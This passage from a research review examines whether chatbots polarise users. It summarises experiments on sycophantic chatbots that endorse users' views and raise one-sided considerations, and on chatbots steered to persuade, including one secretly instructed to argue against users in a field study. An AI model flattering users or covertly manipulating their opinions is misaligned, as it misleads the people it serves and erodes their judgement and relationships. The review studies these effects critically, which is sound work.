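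Cheng and colleagues then tested the effect on 2,405 people in three experiments. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how the ratings of people who got agreeable replies differed from those of people who got disapproving ones.

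| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people already have a settled view of their own quarrels. In letters to the other person, about 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. Neither the tone of the reply nor its label significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced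 them just as much.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval. They explain that they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. As in the political experiments, some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people humbler. The agreeable chatbot in the live chat was fairly realistic, because it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. The live-chat experiment compares something like an ordinary chatbot of the time with a frank critic, and doesn't show how either compares with keeping the quarrel to oneself.

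### The missing other person

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint suggests why agreeable replies made people less willing to apologise. The agreeable chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the dispute, and less likely to bring up that person's point of view. A user who reads only about their own feelings and reasons may stop thinking about anyone else's. This resembles what Rathje and colleagues found with one-sided facts, since in both cases the chatbot leaves out material favouring the other side.

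The analysis was exploratory and covered the chatbot's words, so it didn't establish that the omission changed how users thought about the other person. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested something close to this in a separate study of 1,099 people, with predictions and methods registered in advance. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used an agreeable chatbot blamed the other person no more than people who had used a neutral one did, and they were no less likely to consider the other person's perspective.

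The two findings are compatible. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral comparison and asked about blame and perspective-taking, whereas Cheng and colleagues used a disapproving comparison and asked about being right and making amends. A disapproving chatbot may increase people's willingness to consider the other side more than an agreeable one reduces it. People can also feel more justified, and so less inclined to apologise, without thinking any worse of the person they argued with.

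### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Most of these experiments measured people once, right after a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues studied what happens when someone keeps confiding in an agreeable chatbot. They ran five studies with 3,075 people, not counting the separate study of blame, and used the same version of GPT-4o throughout. They used a second request to the model to remove validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, because language models tend to flatter even without being told to.

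In the first study, a survey of 228 people, participants valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from a close friend or relative than from an AI. Yet in a second study, where 391 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two chatbots, those who used the agreeable one felt they received more of both than those who used the other. A third study asked 592 people to imagine then discussing the same problem with someone close to them. Those who had used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 SD) and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD).

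The three-week study assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable, a neutral or a challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about situations in which uncritical agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Compared with the neutral group, the agreeable group:

- came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD)
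- reported less satisfaction with their social lives away from the chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD)
- spent about as much time with other people
- showed no significant difference in intellectual humility, which is the willingness to accept that one may be wrong.

Chatbots might affect group bias by changing who talks to whom, and these results give that idea limited support. Participants with the agreeable chatbot still saw other people as often, but enjoyed it slightly less. The researchers attribute much of this drop in satisfaction to how participants compared the chatbot with the people around them. Participants felt better understood by those people than by the chatbot, but only by 0.13 points with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 0.56 points with the neutral one.

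The study is also a fairly mild test of the formal models in which a user's confidence grows with every flattering reply. People who used the agreeable chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more than people who used the neutral one. Their certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. However, the chatbot remembered nothing from earlier conversations, and participants could choose a different topic each time, so confidence in any single belief had little chance to build up.

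One result conflicts with Rathje and colleagues' findings. After three weeks, the agreeable group's ratings of themselves relative to the average person were not significantly higher than the neutral group's (a difference of 0.06 SD). The agreeable group showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance. The boost that Rathje and colleagues found may fade quickly, or it may depend on a chatbot endorsing users' political opinions rather than their personal decisions.

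### Choosing and trusting the agreeable chatbot

An agreeable chatbot can affect only the people who use it, so users' choices also matter. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently preferred and chose agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to come back for similar advice.

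In these comparisons, the alternative was a chatbot that opposed or criticised the user, and many people would avoid such a chatbot even if they didn't want flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues included a neutral option in their final study, in which 500 people had a brief conversation with each of three unlabelled chatbots (agreeable, neutral and challenging) and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeable chatbot, well above the third expected by chance, and the rest chose the neutral or the challenging one. Those who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

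Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants did not prefer a more sycophantic version of a chatbot to the ordinary one. People may like a chatbot to be on their side, but no more than chatbots already are.

People also seem to be bad at recognising agreement as a bias. Rathje and colleagues report that participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that users often called agreeable chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of their experiments, the effects were stronger among people who thought the source of the reply was more objective.

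Modellers disagree about whether users discount flattery. People who regard a flattering chatbot as unbiased are presumably closer to the modelled users who take its answers at face value. But participants didn't fully discount the disagreeable chatbots they distrusted, since those chatbots still made their views more moderate.

### From opinions and quarrels to groups

The political experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot told to agree can make individual views more extreme. How much this increases ideological polarisation between parties depends partly on how many people disagree with their own party, because an agreeable chatbot pushes them further from it. Suppose Democrats average 80 on support for gun control and Republicans average 20, and an agreeable chatbot moves everyone 2.68 points further from the midpoint of 50. If all Democrats started above 50 and all Republicans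 below it, the gap between the parties would grow from 60 points to about 65.4. If one in five members of each party started on the other side of the midpoint, the gap would grow to only about 63.2.

That calculation is about policy, not in-group bias or affective polarisation. None of the three teams reports measuring feelings towards an out-group. Rathje and colleagues describe measuring extremity, certainty, enjoyment, perceived bias and participants' opinions of themselves, but not their opinions of the other party or its voters. People who think they are more intelligent than average do not necessarily think their party is better than its rival. Cheng and colleagues asked about a dispute with one person, who might belong to any group. Ibrahim and colleagues asked mainly about friends, partners and relatives, most of whom would be part of a user's in-group, so lower satisfaction with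 them is, if anything, evidence against stronger in-group loyalty.

Agreeable chatbots could still plausibly make people colder towards opponents. For example, one-sided facts might lead users to think that anyone who disagrees is foolish or dishonest, though users would then have to apply that judgement to a whole party or group. The study of blame by Ibrahim and colleagues is the closest test of whether a chatbot's agreement turns users against the other side, and it found no such effect. But it looked at personal conflicts, and people may be more charitable to someone they know than to a party they already dislike.

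In another experiment, reported in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song and colleagues, 2026), people talked to a chatbot that reinforced their opinion, opposed it or gave a balanced view, and then discussed an issue with another person. Participants who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed more agreement with that person than those who had used the opposing one, and they described the person more in terms of friendliness and warmth. Neither group differed significantly from those who had used the balanced chatbot.

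If flattery simply made people more combative, we would expect the opposite. An opposing chatbot may put people in the mood to argue, or teach them to look for weak reasoning, while an agreeable one sets a friendlier tone. But agreeing with one conversation partner is weak evidence of warmth towards a group. A more direct test would repeat the gun control experiment with feeling thermometers for both political parties before and after the conversation, and keep the neutral and pet-chat groups for comparison.

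## Experiments comparing an ordinary chatbot with none

An ordinary chatbot agrees with people, but it also gives them facts and raises points they had overlooked. These facts and points could bring opposing users closer together even as the agreement pushes them apart. Measuring the net effect requires a comparison with people who used no chatbot.

Rathje and colleagues came close to comparing an ordinary chatbot with none through their unprompted and pet-chat groups. A larger experiment has since made that comparison for many other kinds of decisions.

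### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. They took the set from earlier work by other economists, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. It includes investing $1,000, sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and rating a government policy. Most of the decisions could affect somebody's pay. Each one went as follows:

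1. The participant read about the task and said which of two ways they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount".
2. The researchers randomly assigned them, for that decision only, to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.
3. Participants with a chatbot talked to it for two and a half to four minutes. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, described the task and their leaning.
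4. The participant made a final decision.

The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The ordinary one had instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one had the same instructions plus a sentence telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the various options, and had another language model mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that favoured the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. For the more sycophantic chatbot, the figures were 59 points and 77%.

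The main outcome was the gap, in SD, between the average final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

| Condition | Gap between people with opposite leanings | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 SD | – |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 SD | −0.22 SD |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 SD | −0.03 SD (not significant) |

The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides, which moved by similar amounts. Making the chatbot more sycophantic left people 0.18 SD further apart than the ordinary one did, but neither chatbot left people more divided than having no chatbot did.

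But the effect is probably smaller than 0.22 SD. Three of the tasks offered only two options, and someone who already planned to choose "yes" can't move further towards it, so almost any change of mind narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' certainty about their choices instead, the overall narrowing fell to 0.14 SD, which was still clearly significant.

The more sycophantic chatbot also affected confidence. Participants rated how sure they were that the right decision lay on one side or the other, and people with opposite leanings ended up 0.12 SD further apart on this measure with that chatbot than with no chat. The ordinary chatbot did not widen this gap. Heavy flattery can therefore make people surer that they are right while barely changing their decisions, which fits the rise in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found.

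### What experts had predicted

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether experts would expect a chatbot to divide people over topics such as tax bills and investments. They described all 30 tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked them to predict the result. About 85% correctly predicted that the ordinary chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people with opposite leanings further apart. Only 10% predicted convergence as large as the experiment found.

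The respondents answered an invitation sent to professional mailing lists, so they may not represent their fields. Still, many of the experts surveyed expected polarisation in these tasks.

Most of those who predicted convergence expected it for a different reason. They thought flattery would backfire, perhaps by making users suspicious, so that more of it would bring people closer together. Only 6 of the 249 correctly predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would bring people together and that its sycophancy would work against this.

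### Why people moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its slant, as 38% of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, participants' errors were 0.12 SD smaller after using the ordinary chatbot than with no chat. Participants also moved closer together when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations or stated more checkable facts. The balance of considerations predicted their choices better than the amount of agreement or flattery did. Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts seemed to change opinions more than validation did.

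Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision, which the researchers take as a sign of learning. This is weak evidence of learning, because confidence rose at least as much with the more sycophantic chatbot, which stated fewer facts.

The results are evidence against the backfire theory, since more sycophancy produced less convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no evidence that supportive points made users more receptive to opposing ones.

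Extra thinking time is harder to rule out. Participants with a chatbot spent about three minutes chatting between stating their leaning and deciding, while the others decided immediately. Longer chats didn't produce more convergence, but the chats were all of similar length, so an effect could easily have been missed. The more sycophantic chats lasted just as long and barely narrowed the gap, which shows that content matters. Still, the pause could have narrowed the gap in both conditions, with the heavier flattery cancelling most of that effect in one of them. Adding a group that chatted about something unrelated, like the pet owners in the gun control experiment, would show whether the pause alone narrows the gap.

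Users may also have discounted the chatbot's flattery, as they do in Conlon and Schwardmann's formal model. Participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest (0.26 versus 0.10 SD), perhaps because they had learned how much agreement to expect. This is only suggestive, because frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

### The policy and redistribution tasks

Two of the 30 tasks resembled political questions. In the policy task, participants imagined a bill that would raise every American household's income by $5,000 next year but also cause 10% inflation, and rated their support from 0 to 100. In the redistribution task, two other people had competed at transcribing letters, and one had won $3 while the other had received nothing. There was a 75% chance that the winner had performed better and a 25% chance that a coin flip had decided the contest. Participants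 chose how much of the prize to give the loser.

In one conversation about the prize, the participant was leaning towards giving the loser less. The ordinary chatbot agreed that letting the winner keep more could feel fair if performance had played a role, but it also raised the other side by asking how much the possible coin flip mattered. The participant eventually gave the loser 50 cents.

Conlon and Schwardmann show each task's result in a chart, without exact figures. The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, ten of them significantly at a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). The only task with significant divergence at that threshold asked how much people would pay for coffee. So the ordinary chatbot didn't significantly polarise people on either the policy or the redistribution task. But each task had only about 170 decisions per condition, which by a rough calculation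 gives a margin of error of around 0.4 SD. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect on a single task twice as large as the overall average, in either direction.

The nearest exact figure is for the eight tasks with a moral side, which include both of these. On those eight tasks, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.07 SD, which was not significant, compared with 0.16 SD on the other tasks. The difference between the two groups of tasks could also be due to chance, but the evidence for convergence is still weakest for the tasks most like politics.

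Both tasks also leave out much of what makes politics partisan. The description of the bill said that Democrats and Republicans had written it together, so participants couldn't simply follow their party. Across all 30 tasks, the two sides were people who had clicked different buttons and knew nothing about each other. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't measure loyalty to a group or feelings towards it, so their result is closest to a finding about ideological polarisation. They accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identities are involved.

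The conversations were also short, and the chatbot knew only what participants typed. Removing the instruction to be brief doubled the length of its first replies without making them more one-sided. This suggests that the instruction wasn't making the replies more balanced, but it doesn't show what happens over months of conversation with a chatbot that remembers the user.

### Looking up political facts

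In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared chatbots with search engines. It first surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked them for information relevant to their vote, which amounts to 13% of all eligible voters.

The institute then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They researched two of these issues, chosen at random, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. This held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

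The issues that participants didn't research serve as a rough no-chat control. Beliefs improved less on those issues, so the chatbot seems to have informed people. AISI notes that the trials covered one country, a few models and short sessions.

These results are only indirect evidence about polarisation. If voters on the left and right start with different misconceptions and a chatbot corrects both, their beliefs will move closer together. But if the two groups differ in how strongly they believe a true claim, and both move towards it by the same amount, they will be better informed and just as far apart. AISI's account gives averages for all participants, so it doesn't show which happened.

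### Reading a summary of history

A chatbot can also shift its users' opinions in one direction, whatever they thought before. Researchers at Yale and Rutgers tested this with 1,912 Americans, who read short accounts of two little-known events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests for greater representation of ethnic minorities in universities. Some participants read the Wikipedia entries, and others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. They then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

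In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), answers averaged 3.57 after people read GPT-4o summaries and 3.47 after they read Wikipedia, with higher scores being more liberal. The summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from framing and emphasis. The researchers attribute the difference to a liberal bias that GPT-4o picked up in training. But the comparison shows only that GPT-4o's summaries led to more liberal answers than Wikipedia did. Without a group that read nothing, we can't tell how far either text moved people from their earlier views.

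If a chatbot shifts every reader's opinion by the same amount in the same direction, it influences them without polarising them. A company could therefore shift a whole country's opinions without dividing it further. Suppose liberals would average 4.2 after reading Wikipedia and conservatives 2.7, a gap of 1.5. If GPT-4o's summary adds 0.1 to both, the averages become 4.3 and 2.8, and the gap is still 1.5. The liberal average is now further from the midpoint of 3 and the conservative average is closer to it, so attitude extremity rises among liberals and falls among conservatives.

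It is less clear whether the ordinary summaries moved everyone equally, because the published accounts break down the results by ideology only for two other versions, which GPT-4o wrote with a deliberate slant. The liberal version made readers of every ideology more liberal. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that the conservative version had a statistically significant effect only on conservatives. Text that moves conservatives further right and leaves liberals where they were widens the gap between them, even though both groups read the same words and the chatbot had no information about them.

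The effects were small. The researchers chose obscure events because people have firmer opinions about famous ones. Daniel Karell, the senior author, told Dolan that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect. He also suggested that small shifts might accumulate over many uses, which an experiment with a single reading can't test.

### Experiments lasting weeks or months

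One long field experiment now has results on a political outcome. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of getting used to the service, 3,160 people entered the main experiment, which ran from August to the end of September 2026. The researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week on any topic.

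Some participants kept the ordinary chatbot. Others got a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. A third group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD in the intended direction, which was barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. The secret version argued against whatever each user believed, so it should have drawn supporters and opponents together. Adding the two sides' shifts suggests that it narrowed the gap between them by about 0.08 SD.

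The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the secret version had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end 40% had still seen no mention. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

The same obstacle may limit the effect of flattery. A chatbot can reinforce someone's politics only in conversations that touch on politics, which laboratory experiments guarantee by assigning the topic. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue that most Americans seldom think about. Partisans who bring up immigration or the other party every day would give a sycophantic chatbot many more chances to reinforce their views, and an average over thousands of ordinary users could hide a large effect on those few partisans.

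Everyone in this experiment used a chatbot, so it can't show how using one compares with not using one. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues included a group with no chatbot, but it concerned personal advice and relationships. As of December 2026, no field experiment appears to have compared political outcomes between people with an ordinary chatbot and people with none.

The research proposal *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* describes a six-month experiment that would randomly divide 600 to 900 adults into three groups. One group would get no chatbot from the researchers, another would use one freely, and the third would use the same chatbot with instructions to present several perspectives and avoid endorsing any single view. Participants would give their positions on eight to ten issues at the start, after three months and at the end. The researchers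 would also measure affective polarisation, for example with feeling thermometers. If free use left people more polarised than the balanced version did, that would point to sycophancy. If both chatbots reduced polarisation compared with the control group, that would support the argument that chatbots make their users more moderate.

This design would measure feelings towards parties, which all the experiments in this section left out, but small effects would be hard to detect. Even with 300 people in each group, a difference would have to reach about 0.16 SD to be statistically significant, or perhaps 0.1 SD if the researchers used the starting measurements to reduce noise. An effect as small as the one Velez and colleagues found would almost certainly go undetected. People in the control group might also use other chatbots, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. If half of them used one as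 much as the free-use group did, the measured difference would be about half the true effect.

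## Experiments with chatbots given a party or a persuasive goal

An ordinary chatbot has no declared party and no instructions to change anyone's mind, but some experimenters add one or the other. Steering a chatbot, by instructing or training it to move users toward a chosen view or behaviour, can reduce or increase polarisation. A chatbot that argues for the Democrats may win over some Republicans, which brings the parties closer together, but it may also make Democrats more committed, which pushes the parties apart. An average over all participants combines these effects, so we need separate results for participants who already agreed with the chatbot and those who didn't.

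### Arguing for a candidate or a policy

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him.

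Both figures describe persuasion across party lines. If all voters talked to the other side's chatbot, shifts of this size would narrow the gap between the two camps by 5.4 points. The figures don't measure how much talking to the pro-Harris chatbot strengthens a Harris voter's support. That effect matters outside the laboratory, because people who can choose may prefer a chatbot that is on their side.

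*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a very large experiment in Britain on what makes a chatbot persuasive. According to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou et al., 2025), extra training and instructions made more difference than model size or personalisation, and instructions to include a lot of information worked best. Some of the effects lasted for weeks. More persuasive chatbots could also be less accurate.

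Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination shifted people's views by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among those who had initially disagreed. The other participants must therefore have moved by less than 16 points on average. People who already support a policy have less room to move and have probably heard many of the arguments before. A persuasive chatbot that talked to everybody would thus tend to pull a divided public towards one side of the issue and bring the two camps closer together.

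In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington had Democrats and Republicans talk to a neutral, liberal or conservative chatbot while forming opinions on little-known policies and dividing up a city's budget. People moved towards the chatbot's bias whatever their own party, which is evidence of both persuasion and reinforcement. Knowing more about AI protected participants only weakly, and recognising the bias hardly helped. Participants were probably easier to sway because the policies were little known, so few of them would have known their party's position.

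### Do some people dig in?

Some people might become more extreme when a chatbot argues against their views, which psychologists call a backfire effect. Wise and colleagues report such an effect in an experiment on American defence spending. They asked 336 people to rate their preferred level of spending from 1 (cut it substantially) to 8 (raise it substantially), before and after at least six exchanges with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot argued for less spending, one argued for more, and one took no side.

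On average, preferences rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for more spending, fell by 0.44 with the one that argued for less, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the rise differed significantly from the change with the neutral chatbot.

The table gives the share of each political group that moved toward the chatbot's position or away from it. The figures in brackets give the share of that group that moved the same way after talking to the neutral chatbot.

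| Participants and chatbot | Moved the chatbot's way | Moved the opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives, chatbot for more spending | 48% (26%) | 12% (17%) |
| Liberals, chatbot for less spending | 35% (13%) | 11% (13%) |
| Liberals, chatbot for more spending | 37% (13%) | 11% (13%) |
| Conservatives, chatbot for less spending | 23% (17%) | 34% (26%) |

The first two rows suggest reinforcement, and the third suggests that persuasion across political lines was about as strong. The classification is rough because many conservatives in the study already wanted low defence spending.

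Wise and colleagues base their claim of a backfire effect on the last two rows. They write that a third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that argued for cuts and that over half of liberals resisted the one that argued for increases, "reinforcing rather than relaxing their positions". But about half of the liberals who talked to the chatbot arguing for increases kept the same rating, and only 11% lowered it, slightly fewer than with the neutral chatbot. Among conservatives, 12 of 35 raised their rating after talking to the chatbot that argued for cuts, compared with 9 of 35 after talking to the neutral one, so the evidence for backfire rests on a difference of three people.

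Another 178 people started the study but dropped out or completed too few exchanges, and they may have included those who most disliked being argued with. Some people probably do become more set in their views, but this experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot's opposition causes it.

### Allies and opponents who agree or disagree

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, directly measured whether steering changes how people feel about the other party, which none of the experiments above shows. They also varied the chatbot's apparent party separately from its opinions, which is hard to do with human speakers because party and opinion usually go together.

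In a September 2025 experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote down their position. GPT-4.1 then posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them, for up to four exchanges. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. Before and after the conversation, they rated both parties' supporters on feeling thermometers and estimated how much each party would agree with their position.

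Kim and colleagues compared the other participants with those who had talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them, since most political conversations are of this kind. Affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower among people who talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them, 3.1 points lower when a member of their own party disagreed, and 3.0 points lower when a member of the other party disagreed.

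These similar reductions in affective polarisation came about in different ways. The opposing-party chatbot that agreed with people mainly made them warmer towards the other party, by 4.3 points, while the own-party chatbot that disagreed with them mainly made them colder towards their own, by 2.3 points. Only the first change is a clear reduction in hostility.

The comparison does not show whether the other chatbots lowered polarisation or the agreeing ally raised it. A supplementary analysis of the ratings before and after the conversation helps to distinguish these possibilities.

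| Chatbot's role | Change in affective polarisation | Change in perceived polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing ally | +1.8 | +1.7 |
| Disagreeing ally | −1.0 | −3.2 |
| Agreeing opponent | −3.0 | −8.2 |
| Disagreeing opponent | −0.9 | +0.2 |

Affective polarisation rose significantly with the agreeing ally, by 1.76 points (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 3.02). In this analysis, that rise accounts for over a third of the difference between the agreeing ally and the agreeing opponent, and nearly two-thirds of the difference between the agreeing and disagreeing allies. Perceived polarisation also rose with the agreeing ally, but not quite significantly.

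This is the most direct evidence so far that an agreeable chatbot can increase group bias, since the main experiments on flattery didn't measure feelings towards parties. But everyone in the experiment talked politics with a chatbot, so we can't tell whether the agreement caused the rise or whether people would have become slightly more partisan anyway after thinking about an important issue and rating the parties twice.

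Agreement also had opposite effects depending on who seemed to be agreeing. Affective polarisation was 3.1 points higher when an ally agreed with the user than when an ally disagreed, but 2.3 points lower when an opponent agreed than when an opponent disagreed. Averaged over allies and opponents, agreement changed polarisation by less than half a point. Agreement may therefore strengthen group bias when it seems to come from the user's own side and weaken it when it seems to come from the other side.

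Kim and colleagues suggest that conversations reduce polarisation when they break the expected link between party and opinion. Participants came to see the parties as less polarised, but their own positions on the issue became no more or less extreme. However, the opposing-party chatbot that agreed with participants did so whatever their position, even if few people in that party share it. Some participants may therefore have been left with a less accurate idea of the other party's views.

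The disagreeing chatbots may have been too polite for some people to notice the disagreement. Only 54% of people who talked to the disagreeing ally said that it had mostly disagreed with them. Among people who correctly identified their chatbot's stance, the agreeing opponent's effect was somewhat larger, and the disagreeing opponent's effect was no longer significant. That analysis is less reliable than the main one, because people who noticed the stance may have differed from those who didn't.

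The effects also varied by party. Compared with talking to an agreeing ally, talking to a disagreeing ally lowered affective polarisation by 5.1 points among Democrats and by a statistically non-significant 1.0 points among Republicans. Talking to an agreeing opponent lowered it by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 participants answered a second survey that appeared unrelated. The differences in affective polarisation had mostly disappeared and were no longer significant. The one clear effect left was that people who had talked to the disagreeing ally still thought their party was 3.9 points further from their own position on the issue.

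Affective polarisation rose only after conversations with the agreeing ally, which was also the chatbot participants were most satisfied with. They were less satisfied with the agreeing opponent and considerably less willing to discuss politics again with members of the opposing party. A company that chose between these chatbots by user satisfaction alone would pick the agreeing ally.

### Ten minutes with a simulated opponent

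An opponent can make a good impression on someone without agreeing with them. In Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, people talked to a chatbot told to answer as a typical member of the other party. Participants were asked to find out what that party thinks, so neither side was trying to win an argument.

In one of the five studies, 500 Democrats and Republicans spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy. Their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 degrees. This rise can't be compared with the effect of hiding hostile posts on X, which was about half as large, because the X experiment had a control group and this study only compared people's ratings before and after the conversation. Some of the rise could come from people answering the same question twice or guessing what the researchers hoped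 to find.

The same study offers a plausible reason for the warmth. Before the conversation, Democrats thought Republicans cared much less about buying environmentally friendly products than they really do. The chatbot playing a Republican also understated how much they care, answering 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, while real Republicans averaged 3.7. But Democrats' guesses were even lower, so they became more accurate by moving towards the chatbot's answers. People whose beliefs improved more also warmed more, though this correlation can't show that better information caused the warmth.

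Two later studies included control groups but recruited only Democrats. In the first, 679 people talked to a simulated Republican, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played the video game *Space Invaders*. Afterwards, those who had talked to the simulated Republican rated Republicans at 29.2 degrees, and the other two groups rated them at about 17. This 12-point difference may be too large, because exclusions left only 198 people in the simulated Republican group, compared with 244 and 237 in the others. Switching to another browser tab was grounds for exclusion. If people who disliked talking to a Republican were more likely to do this, those who remained would have been friendlier to Republicans from the start.

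The second study, with 1,104 Democrats, also measured warmth before the conversation, which makes its estimate more reliable. A five-minute conversation with the simulated Republican raised warmth by 9.8 points compared with a five-minute conversation about cats and dogs. A week later, the difference was 1.0 point and no longer significant (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 2.5). In an unplanned analysis, Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled this follow-up with the one from the previous study and found a small remaining effect of 0.12 SD, mostly among the more extreme half of participants.

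The researchers also tested whether the conversation affected behaviour. In this experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans spent five minutes discussing either immigration with a simulated opponent or, in the control group, cats and dogs. They then chose between talking to a real member of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes, and had to do what they chose. Of those who had talked to the simulated opponent, 67% chose the real conversation, compared with 61% of the control group. The difference is modest but statistically significant, and it is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please the researchers than a rating on a feeling thermometer.

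People found simulated opponents easier to face than real ones, but not pleasant. In a separate study, the typical participant found three minutes of talking with a human opponent about as unattractive as 9.7 minutes of thinking about death. With a chatbot playing the opponent, the equivalent was 5.1 minutes of thinking about death.

### Arguing against the user's opinion

The simulated opponents mainly answered questions. The chatbot in Hruschka and Appel's *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* instead argued against the participant's most extreme opinion on guns, energy, the budget deficit or the war in Ukraine, without claiming to belong to a party. The paper's two experiments included 1,035 Americans, each of whom sent at least six messages to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o-mini.

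The researchers varied how the chatbot argued. One version was blunt. Another acknowledged the participant's view and hedged its own claims. A third did the same and also listened actively by asking questions about what the participant had said. A control group chatted about firefighters.

In the two experiments combined, the blunt chatbot made opinions 0.28 SD less extreme than the control conversation did, and the listening chatbot made them 0.27 SD less extreme. The chatbot's manner seems to have mattered little for opinions. The first experiment alone showed no significant differences in extremity, so the result depends on pooling the two.

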